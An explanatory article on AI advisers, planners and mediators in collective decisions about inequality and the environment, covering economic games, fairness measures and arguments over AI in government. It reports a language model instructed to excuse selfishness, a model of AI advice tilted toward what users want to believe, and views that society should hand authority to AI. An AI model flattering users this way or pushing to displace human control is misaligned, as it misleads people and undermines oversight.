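# AI advice in collective decisions on inequality and the environment

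## What it means to steer AI toward fair and sustainable outcomes

A collective decision is one that a group makes, or that someone makes for it, and that affects all its members. Governments, companies and researchers use artificial intelligence (AI) in such decisions, including how to divide a budget or a catch of fish, what tax to levy, and which families a welfare office should visit first. Economists, computer scientists and political scientists have studied whether AI can make these decisions fairer and better for the environment, mostly in small games played for money.

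One of these games, from *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), has four players and a pool of 200 units, which the players are told are flowers in a field. Each round a manager, which can be a computer program, hands out flowers, and each player chooses how many to keep as money and how many to put back. The number put back grows by 40 percent, but the field never holds more than 200 flowers, and if it empties, it stays empty.

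Suppose the manager divides the whole field equally, giving each of the four players 50 units. If they all put back about 36 and keep 14, the field fills up again, and after forty such rounds each player has about 570 units. If they all keep everything, they get 50 each and the game ends. But a player who keeps all 50 while the others put back 36 immediately gains an extra 36 units, and because the field shrinks only to 150, this player's next share falls by just 12.5. The other three bear most of the loss. Economists call this a social dilemma because each person gains by keeping more, but all lose if everyone does.

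The manager could instead hand out flowers in proportion to what each player last put back. Players then no longer benefit from free riding, but anyone who returns nothing even once receives nothing, so they have nothing to return and are permanently excluded. Koster and colleagues trained a program that earned the players more in total than either rule and left them less unequal than the proportional rule did.

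The researchers trained the program by reinforcement learning. Over a great many games, the program tries out allocations, gets a numerical score, and shifts toward the choices that raised the score. It practised on simulated players, which the researchers had first fitted to the recorded behaviour of real ones. The score was the total money that all players took home over the whole game. This total is the program's objective, and choosing the objective is one way of steering an AI system, which means shaping what the system brings about. Other ways are through training data, instructions and the rules for its use.

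An objective that is easy to specify may not capture the social goal that designers want a system to pursue. Total takings, for example, are a convenient objective, but a game in which one player earns 400 and three earn nothing scores the same as one in which each earns 100. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, uses the term "goal misspecification" for an objective that is an imperfect proxy for what the developer wanted. The report defines alignment as the tendency of a system to act in line with human intentions or values. That definition leaves open whether the values are those of the developer, the user, a community or all of society. People disagree about who should set the objective as well as what it should be.

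An AI system with a good objective may still do no good, because in most public settings a person decides what to do with its output. Advisory AI informs, recommends or mediates while people keep the final say. Much of it now runs on language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore answer questions and converse in ordinary language. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gave 243 people access to a language model while they bargained in groups of three. The model's proposals created more joint gain than the players' own. But when it only advised, players altered or ignored much of what it proposed, and groups gained significantly only when they could let it act in their place. This was one stylised game, but it is enough to show that a capable system does not guarantee a better group decision, so each needs its own evidence.

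### Four roles

The manager of the flower field designs rules, a role economists call the social planner. A social planner is a person, institution or program that sets taxes or allocations for a whole group. It changes people's incentives but leaves the choices to them. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) applies the idea to a network in which every node is both an individual and a small local pool. The planner is a program that controls only how each pool's yield is distributed, while the individuals keep adapting to local rewards.

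An AI system can also work for individual members of the group, as an adviser that recommends or as a delegate that acts for them. Zhu and colleagues tested a role in between, a coach that comments on a move the user has already drafted. Of the users, 44 percent liked the adviser best and 19 percent the delegate, although the adviser did not produce the largest gains. An adviser also does not necessarily serve the group. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had a language model talk to players about their contributions to a common cause. By changing its instructions, they could make it excuse selfishness instead of urging generosity.

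As a mediator, AI works with what group members say to one another. The Habermas Machine, the best-known example, drafts a group statement from participants' opinions and criticisms. According to *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), participants often prefer its drafts to those of human mediators. Pol.is, an older platform, collects votes and clusters them to map where opinion divides. Both can handle far more opinions than a human facilitator could. However, *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants' attention is still a limit, because they must read, write and come back as the discussion moves on.

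Finally, AI scores cases for officials. A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of how likely a case is to end badly, for instance how likely a child reported to the authorities is to come to harm. Each score concerns one person or family, but the decision is collective because an office can make only so many visits, and its cut-off divides attention among everyone on the list. The official formally keeps the decision but may rely on the score without enough scrutiny, a habit known as automation bias. The bargainers did roughly the opposite with their adviser.

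### Three games

Most of the experiments use one of three games, or a relative of one.

In a public goods game every player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common project that benefits all. *Is intuition really cooperative?* used a version with four players and 40 pence each, in which every penny contributed pays half a penny to each of the four. The group as a whole thus gets back two pence, and the giver only half a penny. The payoffs are easy to work out:

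| What the player does | The other three give everything | The other three give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all 40 pence | 80 pence | 20 pence |
| Keeps all 40 pence | 100 pence | 40 pence |

A player earns 20 pence more by keeping the money, whatever the others do, but if all four keep it, each ends up with half of what they would get if all four gave. Real players' contributions fall between these extremes. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), players began by giving 40 to 50 tokens, but this fell to between 30 and 40 over ten rounds, as usually happens when the game is repeated.

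In the common-pool game, players take from a common-pool resource, a shared stock that shrinks with use and can regrow. *Sustainability is possible despite greed* explains that such a resource is hard to manage because whatever one user harvests is gone for the rest, and because it is difficult to keep anyone out. Perolat (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, lists fresh water, fisheries, grazing land and irrigation systems as examples. Simple theory predicts that self-interested users will ruin such a stock, though human societies have sometimes found stable ways to avoid this. Greed is only part of the problem. *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* (2026) found that most people struggle to learn sustainable use even when their partners are willing to cooperate, partly because the dynamics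 are hard to learn. In the classic game, players take directly from the stock, but in the flower field the manager first sets how much each player can have, rather like a fishing quota.

In a collective-risk game, a group must reach a joint target or risk losing its money. The game models climate policy, where too little effort may be almost as bad as none. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* sets out the original rules. Six people get €40 each, and in each of ten rounds a player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a fund. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they lose the rest with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version. If everyone pays €2 every round, the group reaches the target and each player keeps €20. When the risk is 90 percent, a player who pays nothing in a group that fails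 keeps only €4 on average, yet only about half of the groups reached the target. When the risk is 10 percent, the same player keeps €36 on average, so it makes more sense to let the group fail.

Møller and colleagues used a quicker version, usually with five players. Each player gets 10 tokens a round, the group's target is 6 per player, and a group that misses it has an 80 percent chance of losing that round's money. If everyone gives 6, each player keeps 4 tokens, compared with an expected 2 if nobody gives. But players are tempted to give nothing and let the others meet the target, because if the other four contribute all 30 tokens, the fifth keeps 10.

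### What counts as fair, and as sustainable

The flower-field manager's two simple rules reflect two ideas of equity. Equal shares treat everyone alike, and proportional shares reward people for what they put in. A designer could also give priority to the worst off by judging an allocation on what they receive.

These ideas lead to different contributions when people start out unequal. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, studied pairs in which one player received 36 units a round and the other 12. In the version with a threshold, each player got a reward of 20 if the pair contributed 24 units in total. If both give 12, the poorer player gives up everything they have, and the two finish with 44 and 20. If each gives half, they finish with 38 and 26. For equal outcomes, 32 each, the richer player would have to contribute the entire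 24, and would then do better to contribute nothing, let the project fail and keep 36. Wang and colleagues suggest that richer players may favour equal amounts while poorer ones favour equal proportions. In their experiments with a threshold, unequal endowments lowered the total payoff. Where rewards grew steadily with contributions, groups gained most when the more productive player also had the larger endowment, so a planner who cared only about the total would sometimes prefer unequal endowments.

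For risk scores, equity usually means equal error rates across groups. Suppose a score misses 10 percent of the endangered children in one ethnic group and 30 percent in another. Officials could apply the same cut-off to every family and still protect the second group much less well. The equivalent measure in aid programmes is the exclusion error, the share of people entitled to help or in need of it whom the programme leaves out. False alarms are a different kind of error, so a score that misses the same share of endangered children in both groups can still wrongly flag far more families in one of them.

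These standards all concern who ends up with what, but people also judge how a decision was made. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* draws on organisational research that measures the perceived fairness of a procedure separately from that of its outcome. Procedure matters for legitimacy, which gives people reason to accept a decision, even one they opposed.

When researchers need a single number for inequality they mostly use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all have the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. Take four people with incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The six gaps between them are 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 30, which add up to 100. The formula counts every gap in both directions, which makes 200, and divides by twice the square of the number of people times the average income:

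G = 200 / (2 × 4² × 25) = 200 / 800 = 0.25

For comparison, in 2008–2009 the Gini coefficient for income after taxes and transfers in the mostly rich countries of the OECD ranged from about 0.25 in Denmark to 0.48 in Mexico.

Very different distributions can have the same Gini coefficient. Incomes of 20, 20, 20 and 60 also give 0.25, although the poorest person has twice as much as before, and so do incomes of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Koster and colleagues saw in their data that a group that has depleted its pool can look very equal because nobody has anything. A Gini coefficient should therefore be reported with the total.

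Sustainability here means keeping a shared stock intact, or staying within a safe limit, over time. In the flower field, players who put back 1/1.4 of what they receive, about 71 percent, replace exactly what they took. The collective-risk game has no shared stock, and the group must instead reach a target. Neither version guarantees fairness. A pool can last because the rules have driven out everyone but one careful user, and a group can meet its climate target by having its poorest members pay most of it.

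### What each kind of evidence can establish

Researchers can run thousands of games in a simulation, and even test ruinous policies, without harming anyone, but the results depend on how accurately the model represents people's behaviour. Some researchers now use language models to play the simulated people. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collective decisions for a planet under pressure* warns that these stand-ins reproduce the biases of their training data and can oversimplify the portrayal of marginalised groups. Such errors are especially serious in research on inequality.

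Laboratory experiments assign real people to conditions at random, so a clear difference between conditions can be attributed to the rule or the adviser. But the setting is artificial. Møller and colleagues paid $3 plus a bonus of up to $2.50, and the players in Koster and colleagues' study all came from Britain and the United States. Strangers who play for small sums over half an hour may not behave like neighbours who have fished the same bay for decades.

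Field trials compare groups with and without the AI system in a real office or village, ideally assigning them at random. A good trial can establish that the system changed outcomes there, but often not why, or whether it would do so elsewhere. These trials are slow, and an agency may be reluctant to withhold a tool it already believes in.

Audits and case reports examine systems already in use. An audit can count the people in each group whom a score missed or wrongly flagged, which no laboratory game can do. Case reports reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, though more are written about scandals than about quiet successes. Neither easily shows what officials would have decided without the system. Both are still hard to do without, because a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world, a problem the *International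 AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap.

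## Arguments for and against AI in collective choice

Philosophers and economists have argued about AI in collective decisions largely without relying on experiments, and some of their objections would stand even if every system did well in tests. The most extreme proposal with a serious defender is government by AI. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, imagined programs that form public policy while people keep control over society's direction and basic goals. Advisory AI is a much more modest idea, but the case for it is similar. Politics requires handling a lot of data and balancing short-term and long-term effects, and programs already beat people at some such tasks.

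### What AI could add

One argument is about search:

1. The best policy open to a group is often one that nobody has proposed, because there are too many possibilities for people to compare.
2. A program can compare far more of them, and draw on more data about each.
3. A group that consults the program will therefore find better policies.

People cannot compare every possible policy. A climate package with 20 parts and five possible settings for each has 5²⁰ versions, about 95 trillion, and a ministry might study a dozen. Officials also miss things in the data they already hold. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) is mostly critical of government by algorithm, but he grants that tax agencies are often short of staff and that their officials cannot always see connections between separate sets of financial records. An algorithm can search these records continuously for cases to audit.

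But a program can only compare policies by estimating how well each would work, and the more policies it compares, the more it will tend to overrate the one it ranks first. Suppose the true benefits of the possible policies follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and the estimates add independent errors that follow the same curve. On average, half of any estimated benefit is then error. If the program compares 10 policies, the top-ranked one has an average estimated benefit of about 22 and a true benefit of about 11. If it compares 10,000, the figures are about 54 and 27. The wider search more than doubles the true benefit, so the argument for it still holds. But a group that takes the estimate at face value will overestimate the benefit by about 27 units, and may give up too much for the policy as a result.

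Another argument for AI advice is that a program does not have to win elections. Most climate policies cost money now and bring benefits decades later, so a politician who faces voters again in four or five years gains little from them. A program's recommendations can give weight to the whole century. How much weight depends on its objective, particularly the discount rate, which is the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. Preventing €1,000 of damage a hundred years from now counts as €370 today at a rate of 1 percent, but as less than €8 at 5 percent. Economists disagree about the right rate, partly because it expresses how much people living now owe to those who come later. Someone has to choose a rate before the program can advise, and a program with a 5 percent rate would neglect the next century about as much as any politician would. Elections also let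 voters remove a government whose long-term plan is failing.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh examined where this line of thought can end in his book *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021). Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that people who fear for their lives do better to submit to a single sovereign, the Leviathan, who can make everyone keep the peace. In the environmental version, climate change threatens human survival, and people and states that are free to choose will not do enough about it because each gains by leaving the effort to others. An authority equipped with AI could monitor them and make them comply. Since nobody can enjoy liberty without surviving, people should accept such an authority.

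Coeckelbergh rejects this conclusion. He also distrusts a gentler version in which AI nudges people toward green choices instead of forbidding others, because nudging manages people's behaviour without engaging their reasons. He thinks it is a mistake to define freedom only as being left alone. If freedom also includes the ability to live well and to shape a common life with others, climate policy can add to it. This weakens the supposed conflict between freedom and survival, though people who hold this broader idea of freedom may still leave the effort to others. A more practical objection is that a Leviathan with a badly chosen objective would be very hard to remove. Coeckelbergh and Sætra (2023) treat the choice as a dilemma between technocracy and democracy. They also discuss techno-solutionism, the habit of treating a political problem as if it needed only the right technology.

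A more democratic argument is that AI lets more people be heard. Decisions tend to be better and fairer when those who make them know what the people affected think. But if 50,000 people answer a consultation, an official who spends five minutes on each reply would need over two years of full-time work to read them all. A language model can read them all in a day. Sætra even concludes that an AI technocracy could, in theory, offer better means of participation than people have now.

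Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* accepts that governments can now listen on this scale, but warns that every summary determines what is lost. It proposes that summaries preserve disagreement, that readers can trace each claim to the original comments, and that the people represented can contest the result. Overworked officials also miss a great deal, and it is hard to check which replies they skimmed. So AI may well improve how governments listen, but the people in charge still decide whether to act on what they hear.

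### There may be no group preference to find

A program that has read every comment still has to turn many opinions into one recommendation. Suppose three voters must choose between a carbon tax, tradable emission permits and technical standards for cars and factories:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | Tax | Permits | Standards |
| Voter B | Permits | Standards | Tax |
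| Voter C | Standards | Tax | Permits |

A and C prefer the tax to permits, so the tax beats permits by two votes to one. A and B prefer permits to standards, and B and C prefer standards to the tax. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, and whichever policy an adviser recommends, two of the three voters would prefer a different one.

The order of voting now decides the result. If the chair first pits permits against standards, permits win and then lose to the tax. If the chair starts with the tax against permits, the tax wins and then loses to standards. An AI system that drafts the agenda could pick the winner without changing anyone's opinion.

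The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer rule removes the difficulty in general. He considered rules that turn the rankings of two or more voters, over three or more options, into a ranking for the group, and set four conditions:

- The rule produces a complete ranking without circles, whatever the voters' rankings are.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
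- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

According to Arrow's theorem, when there are three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four conditions at once: it works for any set of individual rankings, it follows unanimous preferences, its ranking of two options doesn't depend on how people rank the others, and no one person always decides the result. The theorem applies to human parliaments as much as to machines, so it is no reason to prefer one to the other. But it undermines the hope that a sufficiently capable AI could discover what the group wants.

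Circles do not always arise. Suppose the only question is how high a carbon tax should be. The three voters favour €20, €50 and €100 a tonne, and each likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite. Then €50 beats both alternatives. But many real disputes involve several questions, usually including who pays.

An AI system might also escape the theorem by using more than rankings. Suppose it could measure how much each policy is worth to each voter, and found that the tax is worth 10 to A, 0 to B and 6 to C. Permits are worth 9, 10 and 0, and standards 0, 5 and 10. The totals are 16, 19 and 15, so permits win. But if C is poor, and the designers decide that gains to C should count double, the totals become 22, 19 and 25, and standards win. Whether to count C's gains double is a question of fairness that better measurement cannot settle, and people disagree about it for the same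 reasons that they disagreed about the policies. Discussion can sometimes bring their rankings closer together, although some critics deny that an AI mediator should aim at consensus.

### Measures and local knowledge

Even a group that agrees on its goal has to give the program something it can measure. The argument against relying on this is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart:

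1. An AI system maximises a measure, which matches the real goal only under ordinary conditions.
2. The harder the system pushes the measure up, the further it moves from those conditions.
3. Past some point, pushing up the measure no longer serves the goal, and may damage it.

This happened in forestry long before computers. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how German states replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species to get the most timber. The first crop grew well, but later crops did worse because the old woods' undergrowth, dead wood and variety, which didn't count as timber, had kept the soil fertile. This problem is more serious than the errors in the search example, where a better estimate still meant a better policy on average. Here, the policy with the highest measured yield was ruining the forest.

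Defenders of AI can answer that ministers also chase measures such as growth figures and polls, and that a program's objective is at least written down, so others can inspect it, add what it lacks, or limit how far the program may go. This is a good answer when somebody notices what the measure leaves out, but public agencies have sometimes failed to notice for years, with consequences for the people whose cases a program scored.

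People on the spot often know what the measure leaves out. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners fail because the knowledge they need, of particular times and places, is scattered among millions of people and never brought together. Applied to AI, the argument is that a good decision about a fishery depends on what its fishers know, and that a program trained on records will miss much of this because the fishers could not put it into words. *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance* (2025) draws a similar lesson for environmental policy, and one of its four principles for a limited use of AI is to value knowledge that cannot be quantified.

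Planners in Hayek's time gathered local knowledge with forms and telephones. Satellites now track fishing boats from hour to hour, and a language model could interview every fisher on a coast, so some of that knowledge is now within reach. But a fisher who knows that the answers will determine next year's quota has a reason to say the stock is healthy, and some skills can be observed only when people use them. The objection that planners lack local knowledge applies more strongly to a social planner that sets the quota itself than to an adviser, because people can overrule an adviser when they see something it has missed. However, they will also overrule good advice, as the bargainers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did.

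### Whether a good outcome is enough

Danaher holds that a public decision needs both good results and a proper procedure. If someone broke into a parliament at night and replaced a bad law with a good one, the law would be better, but citizens would have no reason to accept it as theirs. Judging decisions only by their results would also allow courts to mistreat witnesses whenever this made verdicts more accurate, while a respectful discussion could justify a disaster if only procedure mattered.

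His argument builds on one from the philosopher David Estlund. If political questions have better and worse answers, and some people are better at finding them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund calls this epistocracy, rule by those who know, and objects that rules need a justification which the people under them can understand. Danaher extends the objection to algocracy, a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions:

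1. A legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces how far they can do either.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever a shelf is free. Everyone understands that the purpose is to save space, but the workers can no longer find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher argues that such a general understanding is not enough in politics, because people whom the state can coerce must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind its decisions. Taxpayers, for example, need to know more than that a program picks out likely evaders. He sees three obstacles to this: companies and agencies keep their systems secret, programs that learn their own rules from data often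 cannot be explained, and each new program works on top of many others. Leaving the final decision to an official does not remove the problem, because an official who cannot follow a recommendation is poorly placed to overrule it.

Nevertheless, Danaher does not think people should simply resist such systems, because they would give up too much. For example, smart electricity grids help people use renewable energy, and statistical models predict better than human experts in some fields. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky also argues that automation can protect minorities by limiting the discretion of prejudiced officials, and suggests that privileged people may dislike it for that reason. Danaher does not fully endorse this argument, since programmers can build their own prejudices into a system, but he still counts it as a reason not to resist.

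Another reply challenges the basis of his argument. According to *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. A human ruler who conceals reasons may violate a duty to give them. An algorithm seems to have no such duty, so the usual standards for human governments may not apply to it. This defends rule by algorithm but does little to defend advisory AI, because a minister who follows the advice is still a human ruler who owes the public reasons.

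Sætra considers objections based on participation, transparency and accountability, and concludes that none of them defeats the case for an AI technocracy as long as people set the fundamental goals and can regain control. But most political conflict is about means. Nearly everyone can agree to cut emissions fairly and still argue for years over whether rural drivers should pay more for fuel. If citizens choose only the goal, the program would settle such disputes for them. Sætra describes his defence as shallow in the paper's title, and in a talk summarised by the University of Oslo he argued that people who care about democracy may need new and stronger arguments for it.

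Many citizens may readily accept AI in government. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, reports a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75 percent in China, 40 percent in the United States and 31 percent in Britain. Consent on this scale, if real, would matter to legitimacy. But the respondents were judging a general idea rather than a particular system or decision, and some may only have been expressing their opinion of politicians.

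### Who controls the adviser

People who consult an AI system base some of their beliefs on its answers. Its operator, whom nobody elected, can therefore influence what a great many people believe by choosing its training data and instructions. Møller and colleagues' experiment shows how little effort this can take, since new instructions were enough to make an AI that had encouraged generosity excuse selfishness instead. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models what could follow on a national scale. In the past, elites largely had to accept public opinion as it was, but as AI makes persuasion cheaper, they come closer to being able to choose it.

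Readers can guard against the influence of a newspaper's owner by comparing newspapers, and users can likewise compare AI systems from rival companies. This helps less if all the systems draw on the same skewed sources. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, which looks at an election in Japan, notes that news organisations increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI, while some campaign websites stay open. Models then take in the campaigns' claims as if they were neutral data, and often repeat them uncritically. A party can thus influence an AI system's advice without owning the system.

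AI advice can mislead even when nobody is trying to manipulate anyone. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more than the person it advises about a fact that affects that person's interests. The AI's objective combines accuracy with the person's perceived welfare. Someone with political leanings welcomes some facts more than others, so the AI has an incentive to tilt its advice toward what that person would like to believe.

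The effect of this tilt depends on whether users anticipate it. Those who do can correct for its predictable part, as someone who knows that a scale reads two kilos light can add them back. But they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser, because the AI's messages also vary less with the facts. Users who underestimate the AI's incentive to accommodate them mistake the accommodation for information, and political preferences then distort their beliefs about the facts.

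Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a carbon tax is equally likely to be harmless or harmful to jobs, and a supporter of the tax asks an AI which it is. If the tax is harmless, the AI always answers "harmless". If the tax is harmful, the AI still answers "harmless" half the time. In four such cases, the supporter will on average hear "harmless" three times, and it will be true twice. A sophisticated supporter allows for this bias and gives the answer a two-thirds chance of being right, while a trusting one is certain of it. Neither can find out which of the three answers was false. An opponent of the tax, whose AI is biased the other way, may be certain that the same tax is harmful.

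There is evidence that the benefit of AI advice can outweigh this effect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), conversations with AI made people's choices less polarised on average, and more accurate where a correct answer existed. Making the AI more sycophantic, or more inclined to flatter and agree, weakened the depolarising effect. So the mechanism in Egorov and Sonin's model seems to be real, but at its current strength it did not cancel the value of the information. The researchers warn that results could differ on questions closer to people's identity, which would include much of the politics of climate and inequality.

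Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* proposes that users openly choose a model's political leaning, so that companies do not quietly personalise the advice. Users would then know about the leaning and could correct for it. However, Egorov and Sonin's sophisticated user also knows about the leaning and still learns less.

### The dispute of November 2026

These arguments became a public quarrel between the leaders of AI companies after Axios published a report on 25 November 2026 about Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people. The reasoning is similar to that for self-driving cars, where it makes sense for people to drive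 much less once statistics show that the cars are safer. If AI can prevent disasters better than any person, insisting on human control means accepting deaths that AI would have prevented, which could be irrational or even unethical.

Rival executives opposed this idea, at first without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball of OpenAI had already attacked what he calls the "silent consensus" that AI will sideline humans. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thinks people in the industry accept AI rule mainly because they consider it inevitable, whether or not they think it good. He pointed out that AI has displaced people more slowly than believers in the consensus would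 once have predicted. He also admitted that he could be wrong, and that if companies run by AI began to outcompete those run by humans, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Amodei compared the question to the old debate about autocracy, which would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) says he called AI that governs "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. OpenAI's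 chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month.

The two companies' stated positions are therefore close, and Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building similar products. Axios stood by its report, which also listed his earlier remarks. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address such remarks. Lovely (2026) objected on different grounds in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, arguing that nobody voted for the companies' attempt to build machines that replace people, so a promise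 to govern those machines democratically comes too late.

Amodei's distinction works well for cars and drugs, but less well for decisions whose consequences many people share. A program could entirely handle dividing up a fishing quota or ranking families for a visit from a welfare office, but both tasks are also acts of government.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He said in the Prime Minister's Office announcement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the future of AI "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". He proposed four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public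 should be confident that AI is a force for good. His main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute gave some support to this worry when it found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

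Officials' power to overrule an AI adviser is of little use if they can no longer judge when to use it. The legal scholar Thomas A. Smith, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), considers an adviser that is more reliable than the official it advises. Each time the official defers to it, the decision is sound. But over a career, and in institutions that require officials to justify only departures from the recommendation, the habit of deferring may weaken the judgment that human control depends on. Smith doubts that urging officials to do better can solve this, since nobody has made a mistake. An agency could require officials to justify following a recommendation as well as rejecting it, though this would take up some of the time the adviser saves.

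## Simulated economies and climate negotiations with AI planners

Governments can rarely try out a tax system before they adopt it. Researchers can test one on simulated citizens, and some have let AI design the taxes too. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) at the software company Salesforce trained a social planner to set income taxes for four simulated citizens, while the citizens learned to make a living under them.

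The citizens move around a small map, gather wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. A house earns the least skilled citizen about 11 coins and the most skilled about 22. A citizen's reward rises with its coins, though each further coin adds less, and falls with the effort it spends. One game lasts 1,000 steps and contains ten tax periods. The training works like this:

1. The citizens practise without taxes until they can make a good living.
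2. The planner starts to set taxes. For each period it chooses a rate for each of seven income brackets. It can see incomes and trades, but not skills.
3. The citizens work and trade. At the end of the period they pay their taxes, and the revenue goes back to them in equal shares.
4. Each citizen shifts toward behaviour that left it better off, and the planner shifts toward rates that raised its own score.
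5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat over hundreds of millions of steps of play.

Training the planner and the citizens together is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning because both keep changing. A tax that suited the citizens earlier in training may fail once they have adjusted to it. If the planner tries high rates at random, citizens can also learn that work isn't worthwhile before they have learned to do it well. Zheng and colleagues therefore capped all rates at 10 percent at first and slowly raised the cap to 100 percent.

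### What the planner's score values

The planner's objective is equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality comes from the Gini coefficient G for N people:

equality = 1 − N/(N − 1) × G

The factor N/(N − 1) makes equality exactly 0 when one person has everything.

Suppose four people earn 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins without taxes. The planner then takes half of every income and shares out the revenue equally, and each person responds by earning 1.5 coins less. They now earn 8.5, 18.5, 28.5 and 38.5, pay 47 in tax between them, and get 11.75 back each. The table compares the results with a third economy, in which everyone has the same but a third of the output has disappeared:

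| | Final incomes | Total | Gini | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 67 |
| Half of income taxed and shared | 16, 21, 26, 31 | 94 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 77 |
| Complete equality | 16.7 each | 67 | 0 | 1 | 67 |

The taxed economy scores higher on the formula than the untaxed one, and at the same level of equality it would still score higher until its total fell to about 81. Complete equality scores exactly the same as no tax, although it leaves three of the four people poorer.

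For four people, the score works out to twice the poorest person's income, plus 4/3 of the next person's, plus 2/3 of the third person's. The richest person's income adds nothing to the score, so it matters only as a source of taxes and trade. Someone who thinks a coin is worth the same to everybody would reject these weights, as would someone who cares only about the poorest. The designers decided how much output to give up for equality when they wrote the formula, and the planner only searches for the tax rates that score highest.

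### Results against the Saez formula

The main benchmark was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate on an extra coin at each level of income:

rate = (1 − w) / (1 − w + a × e)

Here w is how much society values an extra coin for people above that income, compared with an extra coin for the average person. The number a depends on how many people earn about that much and how many earn more. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people's incomes rise when the share they keep of each extra coin rises by 1 percent. If w is 0.25, a is 1.5 and e is 0.5, the best rate is 50 percent. If people respond twice as strongly, so that e is 1, it falls to 33 percent.

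In 2020 the AI Economist scored 16 percent higher than the Saez tax formula on equality multiplied by productivity. Compared with an untaxed market, it raised equality by 47 percent and lowered productivity by 11 percent. However, the AI planner was trained to maximise equality multiplied by productivity, whereas the Saez formula is designed to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities.

A second paper with the same main title (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) reported smaller margins when the Saez formula used whichever elasticity worked best. The AI planner's lead on equality times productivity was about 12 percent with four citizens and 8.6 percent with ten. Its lead on a sum of utilities that gives low earners more weight was about 8 percent with four and 2 percent with ten. Two group sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results are no reason to expect a large lead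 in a country of millions.

In a much simpler economy, where 100 citizens only choose how much to work, the planner and the Saez formula arrived at nearly the same taxes. Economists already know the best answer for that economy, so it is a good check on the method. The planner's advantage in the larger game seems to come mostly from trade. When the tax on high incomes rises, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone, the prices of both fall, and the poorest citizens earn less, although they never pay that tax. The Saez formula assumes that people's responses to a tax do not affect one another. The simulation shows how this assumption can lead to a worse tax, but not how much worse it would be in a real economy.

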